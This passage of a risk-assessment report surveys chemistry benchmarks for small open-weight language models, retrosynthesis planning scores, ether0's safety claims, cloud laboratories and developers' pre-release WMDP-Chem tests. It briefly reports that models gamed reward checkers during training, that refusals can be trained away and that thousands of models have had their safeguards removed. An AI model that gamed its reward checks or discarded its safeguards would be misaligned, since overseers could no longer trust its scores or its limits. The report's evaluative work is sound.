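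These results are a reason not to read a WMDP-Chem score as a level of competence. Qwen-2.5-7B got 53.7% on one test of hazardous chemistry and 30.0% on the other. Gemini 2.5 Flash led Qwen-3-8B by almost 18 points on WMDP-Chem but by only 2 on toxicity and safety. The two tests still rank models similarly, with a correlation of about 0.79 between their scores across the 21 combinations of model and mode. WMDP-Chem is therefore fairly good evidence that one model knows more than another, but poor evidence of what share of hazardous chemistry a model knows, because the score depends so much on who wrote the questions and how they marked the answers.

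### School chemistry and the problem of several steps

A model could also fail because it lacks the basics of chemistry. *ChemPro* (Baranwal and Vyas, 2026) tests these with 4,100 questions in four tiers of difficulty. The easiest questions come from online quizzes, the next two tiers from Indian school textbooks, and the hardest from JEE Main, an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. Some questions are multiple-choice and others require a numerical answer.

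The best small models scored close to the maximum on the two easier tiers. Falcon3-7B answered 92% and 94% of the multiple-choice questions correctly on those tiers, but scored 70% on the upper-school tier and 58% on the entrance exam. The best model of about 10 billion parameters scored 62% on the entrance exam, and OpenAI's o1 scored 76%.

A 14-billion-parameter variant of Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 74%, higher than any of the top-scoring models with 32 or 70 billion parameters. The score may reflect real skill, or the model may have seen the exam papers in training, since they are public. Baranwal and Vyas checked for leaked questions by probing GPT-4o, which shows little about what Phi-4 or its variants were trained on.

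The two hardest tiers cover the same syllabus, yet accuracy fell by an average of 13 points between them. Because the ideas were no harder, Baranwal and Vyas conclude that the models had trouble with how the exam combines them. The models often failed when a problem needed more than three steps in sequence, even if they could do each step separately. This is unsurprising, since a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish a four-step problem correctly about 66% of the time if its errors are independent.

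Other common errors were miscalculating the quantities in a reaction, making mistakes with units, and failing to combine information from different parts of a question. The multiple-choice average on the entrance exam was lowest in organic chemistry (50%), the branch most relevant to making complex molecules, and highest in biochemistry (71%).

Some of the apparent model errors are faults in the test. In one published example of model failure, the question is how many moles of electrons are in two moles of fluoride ions, and the official answer is 2. A fluoride ion has ten electrons, so the usual answer would be 20. The official answer counts only the extra electron that gives each ion its charge. In another example, the official solution miscounts the atoms in two of three molecules and reaches the right total because the mistakes cancel out. A perfect chemist might therefore not score 100%,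 though a few such cases don't invalidate the set of 4,100 questions.

The results for Alibaba's Qwen3 models are even harder to interpret. Qwen3-8B scored 13.8% on the hardest multiple-choice tier, where guessing would give about 25%. A score that far below chance usually means the marking program often found no answer to mark, perhaps because the model ran out of tokens before it finished reasoning. ChemDFM, an 8-billion-parameter chemistry model, scored 40.4%. Its lead probably reflects the test set-up, because Qwen3-8B outscores it on the tests in the next section.

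### Reading a molecule, and what chemistry training does to a model

Developers usually test chemistry models on the tasks they trained them for. To compare models fairly, *CHEMSETS* ran specialised and general ones on the same tasks under the same conditions. It combined existing tests with new questions whose answers a program can compute exactly from a molecule's structure. One of the existing tests was ChemIQ, which Runcie, Deane and Imrie (2025) introduced in *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models*. Its 816 organic chemistry questions require short written answers, so models get no help from answer options. Another was the test that accompanies ether0, a chemistry model with 24 billion parameters.

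The table gives scores from the *ChemSets Leaderboard* by ml-jku, a machine-learning group at Johannes Kepler University in Linz. Each score is an average over three attempts per question.

| Model | New structure questions (%) | ChemIQ (%) | ether0 test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, high reasoning | 51.1 | 47.4 | 13.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium reasoning | 33.8 | 20.8 | 10.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 34.8 | 31.7 | 4.1 |
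| Qwen3-32B | 28.2 | 22.6 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.3 | 12.0 | 4.1 |
| ether0, 24B (chemistry) | 2.4 | 13.1 | 45.9 |
| TxGemma-27B (chemistry) | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| ChemDFM-8B (chemistry) | 3.3 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| ChemLLM-7B (chemistry) | 2.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b, high reasoning | 57.2 | 65.6 | 18.9 |

General models with a reasoning mode did far better than the chemistry models on the new questions, and mostly on ChemIQ too. The exception is ether0 on its own test, where it scored more than twice as high as the far larger gpt-oss-120b. Its training made it good at particular tasks, but very little of that skill carried over to the new structure questions, where it scored almost nothing.

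Small general models have also improved quickly. Runcie and colleagues reported that o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 scored 50% to 57% on ChemIQ at their highest reasoning settings, while models without reasoning scored 3% to 7%. The smaller gpt-oss-20b scored 47.4%, close to those three models, although the two set-ups may differ.

The Linz group has since replaced the leaderboard with a new test. Bartmann, Schimunek and colleagues (2026), in *MolecularIQ*, gave 38 open-weight models 5,111 questions about 849 molecules. A model might have to count the rings in a molecule, list the atoms that form them, or write the SMILES of a new molecule with a given number of rings. Standard chemistry software can do all of these tasks easily, and it supplied the answer key. Bartmann and colleagues consider the tasks a minimum requirement, since a model that can't find the reactive groups in a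 molecule has no sound basis for predicting how the molecule will behave.

Small models fell well short of that minimum. Qwen3-30B scored 22.7%, and gpt-oss-20b scored 27.2% at medium reasoning and 35.7% at high. The best chemistry model, ChemDFM-R-14B, scored 8.7%. The larger gpt-oss-120b scored about the same as gpt-oss-20b at medium reasoning (26.5%) but higher at high reasoning (47.5%). All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current small models may well do better.

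For more than 1,000 of the questions, no model gave a correct answer. Bartmann and colleagues examined the written reasoning in 300 failed attempts and found that models usually read the notation and the ring structure adequately, but made mistakes in recognising functional groups (the parts of a molecule that largely determine how it reacts), assigning properties, and working out stereochemistry (the arrangement of atoms in space). The models also lost track of conditions in the question and rarely noticed their own errors.

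All ten of the top models also became less accurate when the test used less standard spellings of the same molecules. Ethanol, for example, can be written as CCO or OCC, and a chemist who understands the structure treats them as identical. The drop in accuracy means the models rely partly on familiar strings of text. *Two Steps from Hell* (Ganeeva, Khrabrov and colleagues, 2025) found that chemistry models have a related problem with questions that combine several pieces of chemical information.

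Models given further training in chemistry generally scored lower on MolecularIQ than the general models they were built from. Only ChemDFM-R improved, and only slightly. The specialised models also gave replies in a valid format less often, by 18 percentage points on average. Bartmann and colleagues suspect that narrow training fits a model too closely to particular tasks and formats.

This matters for open-weight models because anyone can retrain them. Training a small model on chemical text does not automatically make it better at chemistry, and may make it worse. But the ether0 result shows that such training can work very well on the tasks it targets, and a general exam would not show that gain.

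### Advice for chemical emergencies

*ChEmREF* (Surana, Ye and Swayamdipta, 2025) tested whether models could help emergency crews respond to hazardous spills and leaks. The work is protective, but it requires practical knowledge of dangerous substances that school exams barely cover. The chemicals come from a list of 1,035 in the US Emergency Response Guidebook, a printed manual of about 400 pages that crews search by hand.

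The first task was to convert one description of a chemical into another, such as a formula into a common name. The second was to write safety advice on six subjects, such as protective clothing and first aid. GPT-4-Turbo compared this advice with the guidebook and marked it as wrong, partly right or right. The third was an exam of 865 multiple-choice questions from online quizzes for people who handle hazardous materials.

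| Model | Formal names and codes (%) | Everyday names (%) | Safety advice (%) | Exam (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3, 3.8B | 93.7 | 60.0 | 42.7 | 49.0 |
| ChemLLM, 7B | 79.9 | 56.8 | 46.3 | 47.3 |
| Phi-4, 14B | 97.2 | 48.7 | 25.2 | 60.0 |
| Llama-3.1, 70B | 93.1 | 67.3 | 50.7 | 60.0 |
| GPT-4o (closed) | 92.4 | 68.0 | 52.7 | 63.9 |

Model size made less difference than one might expect. Phi-4 matched a model five times its size on the exam and scored 4 points below GPT-4o, a gap that could be due to chance. The judge may partly explain Phi-4's very low mark for advice, because Phi-4 was level with GPT-4o on an automatic measure of similarity to the guidebook's text.

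The models were weakest with quantities. Where the guidebook gives a number, such as an evacuation distance, they supplied a number of the right kind only 20% of the time. Surana and colleagues divided the error in each of those numbers by the correct value and averaged the results. Recommending 300 metres instead of 100, for example, is an error of 2. The average was 2.0 for GPT-4o, 2.8 for Phi-4, 3.8 for Phi-3 and 120 for ChemLLM, which tended to give figures that were far too high. An evacuation zone that is too large wastes effort but may still protect people, whereas an error of that size would ruin the result in most other chemical work.

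On the exam, the models averaged 76% on workplace safety and 47% on the category that covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards. The questions in that category came from only three of the 46 quizzes, so the gap is suggestive at best, though it fits the low scores on ChemBench's toxicity questions.

The high scores for formal names and codes seem inconsistent with the results from MolecularIQ, where much stronger models struggled with the same notation. This may be partly because the guidebook lists substances that companies ship in bulk, and their names and codes appear together so often in databases that a model can memorize the pairs. A model is unlikely to have read the answers to MolecularIQ's questions anywhere. Familiarity with a substance can therefore be mistaken for chemical understanding, and the same confusion affects a more alarming claim about open models.

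### Do models know toxic compounds better?

*Is My Language Model a Biohazard?* reports that twelve open-weight models were all more certain of the structures of toxic compounds than of non-toxic ones. The audit covered 2,000 chemicals, half of them toxic, and measured certainty by perplexity, which describes how badly a model predicts a piece of text. For a text of N tokens, x₁ to x_N, it is

PPL = exp( −(1/N) Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

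The formula averages, on a logarithmic scale, the probabilities that the model gave to each token based on the tokens before it. If a model gives the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A perplexity of 1 means perfect prediction.

The audit calls the pattern an intrinsic bias that may improve models' performance on tasks with hazardous materials. It also suggests that the bias comes from the training data, which is probably enough to explain the result even if the models have no special skill with poisons. Toxic compounds are covered in regulations, safety sheets, news and research that rarely mention many harmless compounds, and some compounds have no hazard label only because nobody has tested them.

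Frequency alone could give one structure a lower perplexity than another, even if the model has learned nothing about toxicity. As a rough calculation, suppose a model has learned exactly how often each structure appears, and one structure of 20 tokens appears 100 times as often as another of the same length. The model gives the more common structure 100 times the probability. Perplexity depends on the twentieth root of that ratio, about 1.26, so the more common structure has a perplexity about 21% lower.

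A model should also find well-known harmless compounds such as aspirin and caffeine very predictable. Fame would be a weaker explanation if the gap remained between toxic and non-toxic compounds that appear equally often in text and have structures of similar length and type. Even then, recognising a structure would not show that a model knows how to make or use the substance.

The audit counts a compound as "toxic" if it carries GHS08, the international "health hazard" symbol, which mainly marks dangers such as cancer, organ damage and harm to fertility. White spirit, a paint thinner, carries it. Substances that kill quickly in small doses have a different symbol, the skull and crossbones. Some compounds carry both, but a sample chosen by GHS08 consists mostly of industrial and workplace hazards. Small models' poor scores on toxicity questions give little sign that low perplexity translates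 into useful knowledge.

### Confidence, and what no exam reaches

Exams can also measure calibration, the match between how sure a model is and how often it is right. If a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and gets 60 right, it is overconfident. Open weights make calibration easier to check because a tester can read the probability the model assigns to each answer. Surana and colleagues list overconfident predictions among the weaknesses that ChemBench and a similar test exposed in chemistry, and Chemistry World also reported that models failed to assess their own accuracy.

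For someone relying on a model, poor calibration can be worse than a low score. If a model that is right 60% of the time flags its doubtful answers, the user knows what to check, but if its wrong answers are as fluent as its right ones, the user has to check everything, which takes expertise that a beginner lacks. Longer reasoning is one possible warning sign. In MolecularIQ, all ten top models produced longer reasoning on average when they were wrong, but this tendency across thousands of questions is weak evidence about any single reply.

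A written exam can establish a model's breadth, calibration and types of error, but not success in a laboratory, which also depends on tacit knowledge. An exam question contains the information needed to answer it and has a known answer, whereas a person at the bench has to notice which observation matters and may have an impure starting material or a faulty thermometer without being told. A model that loses track of a written problem after three steps is likely to be an unreliable guide through a longer procedure, unless the user can catch its mistakes.

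## Synthesis planning by small models, alone and with tools

Small general-purpose models are very poor at planning a synthesis by themselves, but training for the task changes this. In 2026, a trained model with 8 billion parameters roughly matched far larger commercial systems on standard planning problems. Planning programs that cannot hold a conversation also do well, and some are more than a hundred times smaller than that model. All these results are for plans on paper, mostly for drug-like molecules, and a plan can pass every published check and still fail in a laboratory.

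### How software writes a molecule and a reaction

Most of these systems read and write molecules in SMILES, the one-line notation that many chemistry exams for models also use. Letters stand for atoms, and neighbouring letters share a bond. The notation omits most hydrogens, because software can work out how many each atom needs. An equals sign marks a double bond, parentheses enclose a branch, and two matching digits join the atoms beside them into a ring. Lower-case letters mark aromatic atoms, such as the six carbons of a benzene ring. One way to write aspirin is:

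CC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O

The string begins with an acetyl group bonded to an oxygen, CC(=O)O, followed by the ring, c1ccccc1, and the carboxylic acid group, C(=O)O. A molecule can have several valid strings, so testers convert them all to one standard ("canonical") form before comparing answers.

In reaction prediction, a model is given the starting materials and has to name the product. Given salicylic acid, Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O, and acetic anhydride, CC(=O)OC(C)=O, it should answer with aspirin. In single-step retrosynthesis, the model is given the product, such as aspirin, and has to name ingredients that are one reaction away. School laboratories use acetic anhydride to make aspirin, but acetyl chloride can supply the same acetyl group. Retrosynthesis therefore often has several right answers, while reaction prediction usually has one main product.

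Multi-step planning repeats the backward step until every branch ends in something a supplier sells. For aspirin, it stops after one step because both ingredients are on sale. If nobody sold salicylic acid, the planner would have to split that too. The result is a tree with the target at its root. Any one workable reaction is enough to make a molecule, but a single unobtainable ingredient blocks that reaction's whole branch. Typical test problems need much longer routes than aspirin does. In two of the test sets used in *Solvent* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the reference routes average 5.5 and 7.5 reactions.

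### What the scores measure

Exact match and the round-trip check are the usual measures for a single step. For each product pᵢ in a test of N products, r̂ᵢ is the model's top answer for the set of ingredients, and rᵢ* is the set recorded in the patent or paper. C( ) converts to the standard spelling, F is a separate model that predicts reactions forwards, and 1[ ] equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise.

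Exact match = (1/N) Σ 1[ C(r̂ᵢ) = C(rᵢ*) ]

Round trip = (1/N) Σ 1[ C(F(r̂ᵢ)) = C(pᵢ) ]

If the recorded reaction makes aspirin from acetic anhydride and the model proposes acetyl chloride instead, the answer fails the exact-match test. It still passes the round-trip test if F predicts that the proposed ingredients give aspirin.

Exact match is too strict. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RetroDFM-R*, took 100 reactions for which their model's answer differed from the record and asked chemists to compare the two without knowing which was which. The chemists rated the model's answer better or equally good in 66% of the judgements. The model's exact-match score was 60% to 66%, depending on the set-up, so if two-thirds of its "wrong" answers are acceptable, roughly 87% of all its answers are.

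Round-trip scoring has a different weakness, because a model marks the answers. In *Single-step Retrosynthesis via Reinforcement Learning from Forward Feedback*, Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small retrosynthesis model with rewards from a forward model, and its round-trip score rose from 83.1% to 90.1%. The same forward model also did the final marking, so some of the gain may come from learning that model's quirks. With different reward weights, the round-trip score reached 93.8%, but exact match fell from 57.9% to 48.7%. Lan and colleagues state that round-trip success does not prove that a reaction works.

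Round-trip scores from different papers are also hard to compare. For LocalRetro, an older program, Lan and colleagues report 65.6% for its top answer, while Zhang and colleagues report 89.5%. Both groups used the same public set of patent reactions and the same kind of forward model, the Molecular Transformer. The 24-point difference is larger than most improvements reported in new papers.

The traditional measure for whole routes is the share of targets "solved", and it is the most misleading of the three. *Procrustean Bed for AI-Driven Retrosynthesis* (2025) points out that a route usually counts as solved if all its starting materials are in a supplier's catalogue. The test doesn't cover the reactions in between, so a route with chemically nonsensical steps can pass. The alternative is to check whether a program reproduces a known route, but that penalises good new routes.

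The planner in *Verification-Guided Retrosynthesis* (Shi and Zhuo, 2026) found a route to purchasable materials for 172 of 190 targets, or 90.5%. When a forward model checked each reaction in the first route found, every step passed for only 58 targets, or 30.5%. Continuing the search and checking further routes raised the number to 97. The 90.5% figure therefore overstates what a chemist could use, though 30.5% is not the true share of workable routes either, because the forward model also makes mistakes.

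A route may fail even if every reaction in it passes. *Project Ariadne* (2026) describes a predicted route as a high-level plan based on the untested assumption that workable conditions exist for each step. The one-step plan for aspirin meets all the measures above, yet it leaves out the temperature, the time and the way to separate aspirin from leftover salicylic acid. Moisture can also slowly turn the product back into salicylic acid. Longer routes lose material at each stage. If each of seven steps gives an 80% yield, about 21% of the possible product remains (0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21). A planner that checks only identities would score that route the same as one with almost no yield.

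### General models against models trained for the task

General models do badly even on single reactions. On the patent set USPTO-50K, Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 matched the recorded ingredients 21.8% of the time, the best result for a general model. Qwen3-8B scored 0.0% on about 5,000 test reactions, many of them routine. Trouble with the answer format may partly explain that score, but the model also ranked near the bottom on other tests.

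Zhang and colleagues built RetroDFM-R from Qwen3-8B and measured its exact-match accuracy after each stage of training. Further training on 24 million examples, which included translating between names and SMILES and predicting reactions in both directions, raised accuracy from zero to 30.4%. Training the model to imitate explanations written by another model raised it to 39.8%. Reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and a reward favours the correct ones, raised it to 60.4%. Generating many answers from different SMILES strings for the product and ranking them gave 66.1%.

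Broad training in chemistry did much less. ChemDFM scored 17.9% on the same test, below GPT-5.2, which fits its poor results in *CHEMSETS*.

RetroDFM-R also recovered published routes to four drug-like compounds, the longest with eight steps, although neither the compounds nor their intermediates were in its training data. This is limited evidence of planning ability, because the published steps were not always the model's first suggestions. For the asthma drug salmeterol, they ranked fourth, fourth, second and first, so somebody without the published route might have to consider up to 32 combinations (4 × 4 × 2 × 1) to find it.

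Solvent, the 8-billion-parameter model from Wang and colleagues, proposes an entire route, receives a list of which starting materials are in a catalogue, and revises the route over up to five turns. A route succeeds only if all its starting materials are in stock and every reaction passes an automated chemical check. This test is stricter than the usual meaning of "solved". The other models in the table also had up to five turns.

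| Model | Total parameters | Set with the longest routes (%) | Average of four sets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 billion | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3.6-Flash | 35 billion | 10.0 | 11.1 |
| R³ (trained for retrosynthesis) | 8 billion | 19.0 | 19.0 |
| Solvent (trained for retrosynthesis) | 8 billion | 62.0 | 61.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 38.0 | 42.7 |
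| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 54.3 | 63.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | undisclosed | 58.6 | 63.6 |

Solvent's average differs from those of GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3 by less than two points, which is well inside sampling error because Wang and colleagues tested the costlier models on only 400 targets. But the comparison favours Solvent in one respect, because the program that scored the final routes also supplied the main reward during Solvent's training, and GPT-5.5 was not trained with it. Solvent may have learned to exploit some of the program's errors as well as learning chemistry, and a test with an independent scoring program would show to what extent it did.

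*Reinforced Reasoning for End-to-End Retrosynthetic Planning* (2026) reports that general models scored at most 1.9% on RetroBench, a multi-step test, while its own trained model, ReTriP, scored 39.7%. This agrees with the Solvent comparison for small models as released, but seems inconsistent with GPT-5.5's score. The two papers used different test sets and different general models. The general models tested on RetroBench also had only one attempt, while the large models in the Solvent comparison could see which materials were missing and try again.

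### ether0 and its developers' statement on safety

FutureHouse released ether0, a 24-billion-parameter chemistry model, with open weights in June 2025. It was built by training a Mistral model on 640,730 problems whose answers are molecules or reactions (Narayanan, Bou et al., 2025, *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*). About 67,000 of these were single-step retrosynthesis problems. For these, the model earned a reward if the ingredients it proposed were purchasable and the Molecular Transformer predicted they would produce the target.

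Those retrosynthesis problems were fairly easy by design. The developers made the targets by applying known reaction patterns to building blocks from a supplier's catalogue, so each target was expected to have a one-step answer, which is not guaranteed in real planning problems.

On forward prediction, ether0 reached 70% accuracy after training on about 46,000 reactions. The Molecular Transformer, trained on nearly 480,000, scored 64.1% on the same questions. When the developers retrained it on ether0's smaller set, it stayed below 30%. A language model's earlier training seems to reduce the number of reactions it needs. The comparison with the original Molecular Transformer slightly favors ether0, because only ether0's training data came from the same collection as the test questions.

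Narayanan and colleagues report that the specialised training removed the model's ability to chat over several turns and did not cover tool use. They also expect weak results in inorganic chemistry. With earlier versions of the reward, the model met numerical targets by adding implausible chemical groups, until the developers added a check against the structures of known molecules.

In Narayanan, Braza and colleagues (2025), *ether0*, FutureHouse states that it trained the model to refuse to design internationally controlled compounds, and that the model has "little to no utility" for tacit knowledge such as setting up reaction conditions. A copy of the model's documentation, FutureHouse's *ether0*, specifies that the refusals cover compounds on Schedules 1 and 2 of the Chemical Weapons Convention. It also claims that the model gives no uplift on purification or scale-up beyond a web search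 or a language model of similar size.

Users can train the refusals away, but the claim about practical knowledge is more persuasive. The developers rewarded the model for producing structures, and a model that answers only with molecules can't explain why a reaction has stalled. However, they support the claim with reasoning about the model and their own adversarial testing, and report no trial comparing people with and without it. They also argue in the documentation that the structures of toxic compounds are generally known, so a model that can alter toxicity adds no safety risk. That argument is reasonable for known compounds but does not cover new ones.

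### Planning software that is not a general language model

Synthesis-planning software existed long before chatbots. One common design stores reaction templates, rules that describe which bonds a known type of reaction forms. The program finds templates that fit the target, a small neural network ranks them, and a search algorithm selects which branch to extend next. Other programs use no templates and translate a product's SMILES string directly into those of its ingredients.

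Retro*, which Shi and Zhuo used as their starting point, shows that the search can be simple. It gives each reaction R proposed for molecule x a penalty of −log p(R | x), where p is the probability that the single-step model assigns to the reaction. Adding penalties along a route is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the route with the lowest total penalty has the highest overall probability under the single-step model. For example, a two-step route with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 has a penalty of 0.69 + 0.92 = 1.61, which is −log 0.2. The penalty reflects how often similar reactions appear in the data and doesn't measure whether this particular reaction would work.

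These programs compete with much larger language models. On USPTO-50K, the dedicated program EditRetro scores 60.8%, while the language model RetroDFM-R scores 66.1% with its full set-up. On a larger and noisier collection of about a million patent reactions, EditRetro has the slightly higher top-answer score, 52.2% against 51.3%. RetroDFM-R also explains its choices, which may help a chemist spot an error, but its advantage in accuracy is modest.

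Lan and colleagues reached 57.9% with about 50 million parameters, 160 times fewer than RetroDFM-R. Their model uses the same basic architecture as a chatbot, but it was trained only on reactions and outputs only molecules. Scores for versions with 30 million to 100 million parameters differed by only a few points.

Wang and colleagues report that Solvent plans whole routes better than the older search programs at every search budget they tried. Some of those programs still do well. An improved version of Retro* found successful routes for 84% of targets in the 190-target patent set with a search budget of 500. Small specialised software can therefore already do much of the planning that a specialised language model can, which lowers the marginal risk of another small model.

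### Is model size the right thing to watch?

In a 2022 exercise, before chatbots were in wide use, Fabio Urbina and colleagues worked with a commercial drug-discovery model, which proposes new molecules with chosen properties. According to the OPCW working group, they changed its settings and it generated tens of thousands of molecules with very high predicted toxicity, some of them related to known chemical warfare agents. The working group takes this as evidence that such models can reduce the expertise needed to explore hazardous chemistry.

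The exercise is limited as evidence about weapons. It produced a list of structures with predicted properties, and predictions of toxicity can be wrong. A structure also doesn't provide the synthesis route, materials or practical skill needed to make the compound. But the exercise does show that a specialised program raised a concern about chemical design, and a rule based only on the size of general language models would not have covered that program.

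In synthesis planning, too, what a model was trained to do explains more of the differences in scores than its size does. Qwen3-8B averaged 0.2%, while Solvent, which has the same number of parameters, averaged 61.9%. GLM-5.2, with 753 billion parameters, scored lower than the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.6-Flash, though its low score may have as much to do with format or the limit on output length as with chemistry.

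A model's size is still some evidence of its capability. Larger models recall more hazardous chemical knowledge, as their WMDP-Chem scores showed, and the strongest general models in the Solvent comparison are very large. It is fair to expect weak planning from a small model that has had no special training, but if its weights are open, that expectation holds only until someone adds the training. Assessors would learn more by also examining the reaction data used in training, the tools connected to the model and the scores of specialised versions.

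### What search and planning tools add

Solvent depends heavily on catalogue lookup, one of the simplest tools a planner can have. Its average success rate rises from 18.75% with the least interaction to 61.86% with all five turns. The lower figure is almost the same as that of R³, an 8-billion-parameter model that writes a whole route in one attempt, so much of Solvent's lead over R³ seems to come from using feedback well.

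The lookup did not make up for a model's lack of chemistry knowledge. Qwen3-8B also had five turns and solved almost nothing. A lookup showing that an ingredient is unavailable helps only if the model can propose a sensible replacement.

Checking reactions during the search also helps. In the tests by Shi and Zhuo, 97 of the 190 targets had a fully accepted route when the program checked only finished routes. Removing each rejected reaction from the search raised this to 113, and giving priority to accepted reactions raised it to 119. In a separate comparison with no limit on the number of checks, the share of targets with such a route rose from 61.1% to 71.1% when the program waited for a complete candidate route before favouring its accepted steps. Favouring an accepted reaction earlier can keep the search on a route that fails at another step.

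A language model can also leave the chemistry to other software. *DeepRetro* (2025) tries a template program first and asks a language model for a step only when that fails. Software then checks the proposed molecules for validity and stability, and a chemist can intervene. *Reaction precedents extend retrosynthetic prediction beyond training coverage* (2026) kept the planners fixed and varied the single-step model. Its own single-step models solved more targets than every rival in all nine combinations of planner and test set, including those in which a language model steered the search. The quality of such a system depends a good deal on its specialised part.

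Some small models have trouble even operating the tools. *Representation Alignment as a Bottleneck in LLM-Based Retrosynthesis Planning* (2026) had language models translate synthesis problems into a formal language for a conventional planning program. Qwen2.5-14B wrote valid problem files every time. The reasoning version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a newer and larger model, did so between 0% and about 20% of the time, depending on the size of the data set. The planning program needs a valid file to produce any route, though a valid file does not guarantee a good one. Someone with programming experience could probably repair the format, so this is mainly an obstacle for beginners.

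### What the benchmarks leave out

Nearly all the test molecules come from drug research or patents. USPTO-50K draws on US patents from 1976 to 2016, and the largest set in the Solvent comparison samples a database of biologically active compounds. The scores could therefore be too high or too low for other classes of molecules. Patents also record successes far more often than failures, so they give a model few examples of reactions that look plausible but fail.

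The benchmarks measure even less of the work after planning. A reaction that runs well in a small flask may overheat in a large vessel, because volume grows faster than the surface that sheds heat. Purification depends on which by-products form, and most retrosynthesis tests don't cover by-products. Neither the benchmarks nor written exams test troubleshooting at the bench. Chemists who rate proposed reactions on paper can catch implausible chemistry, but they cannot observe scale-up, purification or troubleshooting either.

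### Automated laboratories and the OPCW group's findings

Automation could eventually take over some of this practical work. The OPCW group distinguishes cloud laboratories, where the provider's machines carry out instructions that customers send over the internet, from self-driving laboratories, where software also chooses the next experiment from the results of the last one. The group cites a count by the research organisation RAND of 15 organisations that run cloud laboratories. Outside users can operate some self-driving laboratories remotely, and the designs are moving from custom-built systems towards standard modules.

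The group finds that the choice of conditions and repeated optimisation, like route planning, are shifting from chemists to digital systems. If a planning tool sends its output straight to a remote laboratory, the user doesn't need to handle materials or equipment, so authorities that monitor purchases of chemicals and equipment would see only part of the activity. The group therefore expects identity checks, access controls and records of submitted jobs to become more important.

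According to the group, some vendors of planning tools do little or nothing to verify users, and anyone can install open-source tools locally. It recommends that the OPCW keep a current list of vendors, with special attention to publicly accessible tools that have no verification, and work with member states to develop indicators of misuse. It also says the OPCW could use the same software to look for unfamiliar chemicals of concern and for gaps in the treaty's lists before anyone exploits them.

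The group based these findings on published reviews and expert briefings, and did not measure how far a small language model could get with such a laboratory. According to a review it cites, the future of self-driving laboratories is hard to predict because cost, intellectual property and security all affect it. It is reassuring that the provider of a remote laboratory, unlike the developer of a downloaded model, receives the user's instructions, supplies or handles the materials, and can refuse the job.

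## Developers' and governments' assessments before release

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back, so its main chance to assess the chemical risk is before release. Two developers of open-weight models published detailed assessments in 2026. Meta tested Code World Model, which has 32 billion parameters, and the company Reflection AI tested Beam, which has about 501 billion. Only Code World Model counts as small. Both developers used a single test of hazardous chemical knowledge, WMDP-Chem, and justified release by comparing their model with others that anyone could already download.

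### Meta's tests of Code World Model

Code World Model writes and analyses computer code. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (May 2026) compares it with three much larger open models. The margins are 95% intervals.

| Model | Total parameters | WMDP-Chem (%) | WMDP-Bio (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | about 400 billion | 76.5 ±4.2 | 86.4 ±1.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 73.3 ±4.3 | 86.3 ±1.9 |
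| Qwen3-Coder | 480 billion | 65.9 ±4.6 | 83.2 ±2.0 |
| Code World Model | 32 billion | 64.6 ±4.5 | 78.1 ±2.3 |

In chemistry, Code World Model and Qwen3-Coder, a model fifteen times its size, differ by 1.3 points, which is within the margin of error of about 6.4. Code World Model scores 8.7 points below gpt-oss-120b, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance. Qwen3-Coder also scores below gpt-oss-120b despite having four times as many parameters, possibly because Qwen3-Coder, like Code World Model, is a coding model and gpt-oss-120b is a general one. In biology, Code World Model trails Qwen3-Coder by 5 points, which is more than the margin of error of about 3.

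Meta made some effort to get each model's best performance. It allowed up to 65,536 tokens per answer and tried six system prompts (instructions placed before the question) on Code World Model. The model did best with no system prompt, but the published comparison covers four biology tests and no chemistry tests, and some of the prompts told the model to act as a biologist or virologist. A prompt written for chemistry might have raised the WMDP-Chem score a little. On the biology tests, the best and worst prompts differed by at most about 5 points.

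A bigger omission is malicious fine-tuning, in which a user retrains the model to remove its safeguards or strengthen harmful abilities. Meta left it out because it assumed that a malicious user is not an expert in developing language models, but it plans to include it in future. This assumption is weak for an open-weight model, because one expert can publish a modified copy that non-experts can download. Casper and colleagues counted thousands of models with their safeguards trained away.

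Code World Model refused none of the 408 WMDP-Chem questions, so removing refusals would not have changed its chemistry score. The score is a weaker guide to what the model could do after training for a new skill. Specialised training took 8-billion-parameter models from almost no ability to plan syntheses to roughly matching leading commercial systems, and WMDP-Chem would probably not have revealed that potential beforehand.

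Meta's policy for advanced models describes two catastrophic outcomes in this area: the spread of medium-impact chemical and biological weapons to people with low or moderate skill, and the spread of high-impact biological weapons to highly skilled people. Meta designed its tests mainly around biological agents, so the WMDP-Chem results are the only direct evidence on the chemical part of the first outcome.

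### Reflection AI's tests of Beam

Beam is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 23.4 billion of its 501.3 billion parameters on each token, and it is far too large for a workstation. It belongs in this comparison because its developer tested chemical knowledge no more thoroughly than Meta did, despite having far more resources than most makers of small models.

According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam scored 62.4% on WMDP-Chem, among open models whose scores ranged from 58.6% to 78.2%. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored highest, followed by GLM-5.2 (77.5%) and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 (77.0%).

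Beam's 62.4% and Code World Model's 64.6% are not directly comparable, even though both models answered the same questions. Code World Model reasoned before writing out its answers, while Reflection AI tested Beam with the likelihood method, which does not let the model reason. In the Shanghai laboratory's tests, reasoning added about 7 points to the scores of two Qwen models. A similar gain would put Beam at about 69%.

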